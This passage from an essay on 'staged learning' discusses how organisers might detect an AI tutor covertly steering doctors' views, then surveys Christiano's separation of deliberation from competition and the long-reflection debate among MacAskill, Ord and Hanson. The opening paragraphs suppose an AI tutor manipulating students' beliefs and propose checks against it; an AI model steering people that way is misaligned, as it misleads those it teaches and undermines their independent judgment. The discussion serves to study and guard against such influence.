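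The first tutor may have taught its students something that the other courses missed, or it may have steered them. To find out, the organisers could ask these students what convinced them and have someone else present that reason to the other groups. If the reason convinces those groups too, and they can check any facts it depends on, it is more likely to be a good one. If it convinces people only when the first tutor presents it, the organisers should suspect that the tutor steered its students.

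Separately built tutors can still share a bias, because their developers may have trained them on much of the same human writing, so some groups need to learn without AI. These groups also provide the baseline that Carroll and colleagues and *Constructive Alignment* require, since they show roughly how doctors' views develop without an AI tutor. The baseline won't be perfect, because these doctors will pick up an AI's words from colleagues. And if only an AI understands the domain, their teachers may have little to teach them beyond the results of experiments.

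Doctors should also write down their opinions on doubtful cases before the first lesson, along with the kind of reason that would change their minds. Experiments with AI writing assistants suggest that people's views can change without their noticing the influence, so a doctor's memory of what she used to think isn't enough. If she later changes her mind for a reason of the kind she described, the record supports the change. If she can't explain the change, a colleague who hasn't taken the course should talk to her about it.

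Her earlier opinion shouldn't automatically override her later one, though, because then she could never change her mind. A believer in miasma might have written that nobody could ever persuade him that creatures too small to see cause influenza. The organisers could also ask whether the course is a good way to learn, putting the question to each doctor before and after it and to a group who never took it. If they all approve, the course passes a modest version of Carroll and colleagues' last test. If they disagree, the organisers should find out why before they teach anyone else.

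A company that sells brain machines profits if doctors decide that later approval is enough, so it shouldn't build the tutor, choose the cases or pay the people who compare the results.

### Competition and deliberation

Commercial pressure is one example of a wider problem that Christiano discusses in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. He uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what people want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements, while "competition" includes making money, campaigning for office and fighting wars. He worries that competition pushes people to adopt whichever ideas spread best and to hand power to whichever AI is available first.

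People could stop competing until they had finished thinking, but they would have to halt any economic development that might give someone an advantage. Christiano prefers to let competition and thinking continue separately. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could each have an AI that earns money for them and protects them while they think at their own pace. Once they knew what they wanted, they could tell their AIs what to do with the money.

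He admits that persuasion doesn't clearly belong to either side. Alice and Bob need to talk, because each knows things the other doesn't. But each can mislead the other, which gives both a reason to become smarter faster than they would like. If they think separately for a long time, they may find it hard to trust each other when they meet again. Their relative power matters too. While neither knows whose AI will win, both would gladly agree to treat the loser well, but the winner may be less willing afterwards.

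Competition also corrects some mistakes, because a community that reasons badly about facts ordinarily tends to lose influence to one that reasons better. If an AI protects a community's share of the world's resources whatever the community believes, the community may never have to improve its reasoning. Christiano finds this worrying, though he still favours the separation on balance.

Wei Dai, who has written about these problems for years, thinks the danger is greater than Christiano does. In the discussion of the essay, he suggests that today's standards of reasoning spread largely because societies that had them conquered others or lived better. Without such pressure, he thinks, standards might drift as fashions in clothes do. He guesses that failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses about 20 per cent, which would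 still be an enormous loss, and sees little evidence that societies would go backwards permanently. According to another comment, bad deliberation is about as important a problem as AI alignment, and people invest an estimated ten to a hundred times less in dealing with it.

Staged learning keeps some of this discipline, because people still compete in the domains they have opened, and those who study a closed one have to predict the results of experiments. A group that believes nonsense about brain machines will keep making wrong predictions. But a group that has drifted into a strange view of what counts as a patient's own decision might predict everything correctly, so neither competition nor experiment would correct it.

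### The long reflection

William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued that humanity should first make its own destruction very unlikely and then set aside a period of history for deliberation, called the long reflection. During it, people would put off irreversible projects, such as settling other star systems, until they had worked out what is valuable. Under the Global Priorities Institute's definition, which Stocker quotes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, it might last tens of thousands of years. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, a small part of a future that might last for billions of years.

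The economist Robin Hanson disagrees strongly in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that many small choices tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. He thinks only something like a world government could prevent this for centuries. People would get used to a world in which little changed, and if a small group could veto an end to the reflection, it might continue forever.

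Contributors to *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reply that most human societies changed very slowly before the Industrial Revolution, so people may be well suited to slow change. One would prefer even an endless reflection to extinction or to a future in which economic pressure had destroyed most of what people value. Hanson would rather have an economy of simulated human brains, competing without restrictions, than an endless reflection. He also doubts that the restrictions people chose after a long reflection would improve the future much.

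The reference article *Long reflection* reports a different objection, that people can't postpone all irreversible decisions until humanity is safe. Making humanity safe may itself require permanent choices about world government, settling space or improving human minds, which people were meant to make only after thinking them through.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that the pause could make people worse at thinking. Engineers and businesses suffer when they misunderstand the world, which encourages habits of careful thought that also help in moral philosophy. If the economy stopped growing, people could gain only at each other's expense, and they might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. The essay instead proposes that people reflect while they continue to build and explore. A commenter adds that people with no urgent problems to solve might form different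 values from those who see suffering around them, but doesn't say which values would be better.

Staged learning is a more limited kind of pause that closes particular domains to AI and lets everything else go on. But everyone would have to keep AI out of the same domain, and the people who decide when it opens could always ask for another year of study. A legislature could reduce the risk of endless delay by making each closure expire unless legislators voted to renew it. People who wanted the domain open would then only have to block the vote, so this would protect against delay better than against haste.

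MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he uses the word "viatopia" for any intermediate state that puts society on course for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. It might combine a very low risk of catastrophe with keeping many options open and helping better arguments win over time. He contrasts this with solving the most urgent problems one by one, which he thinks won't be enough when AI creates many huge problems at once. The same criticism applies to staged learning, because a regulator who carefully considers one domain at a time may miss the combined effects of several open domains.
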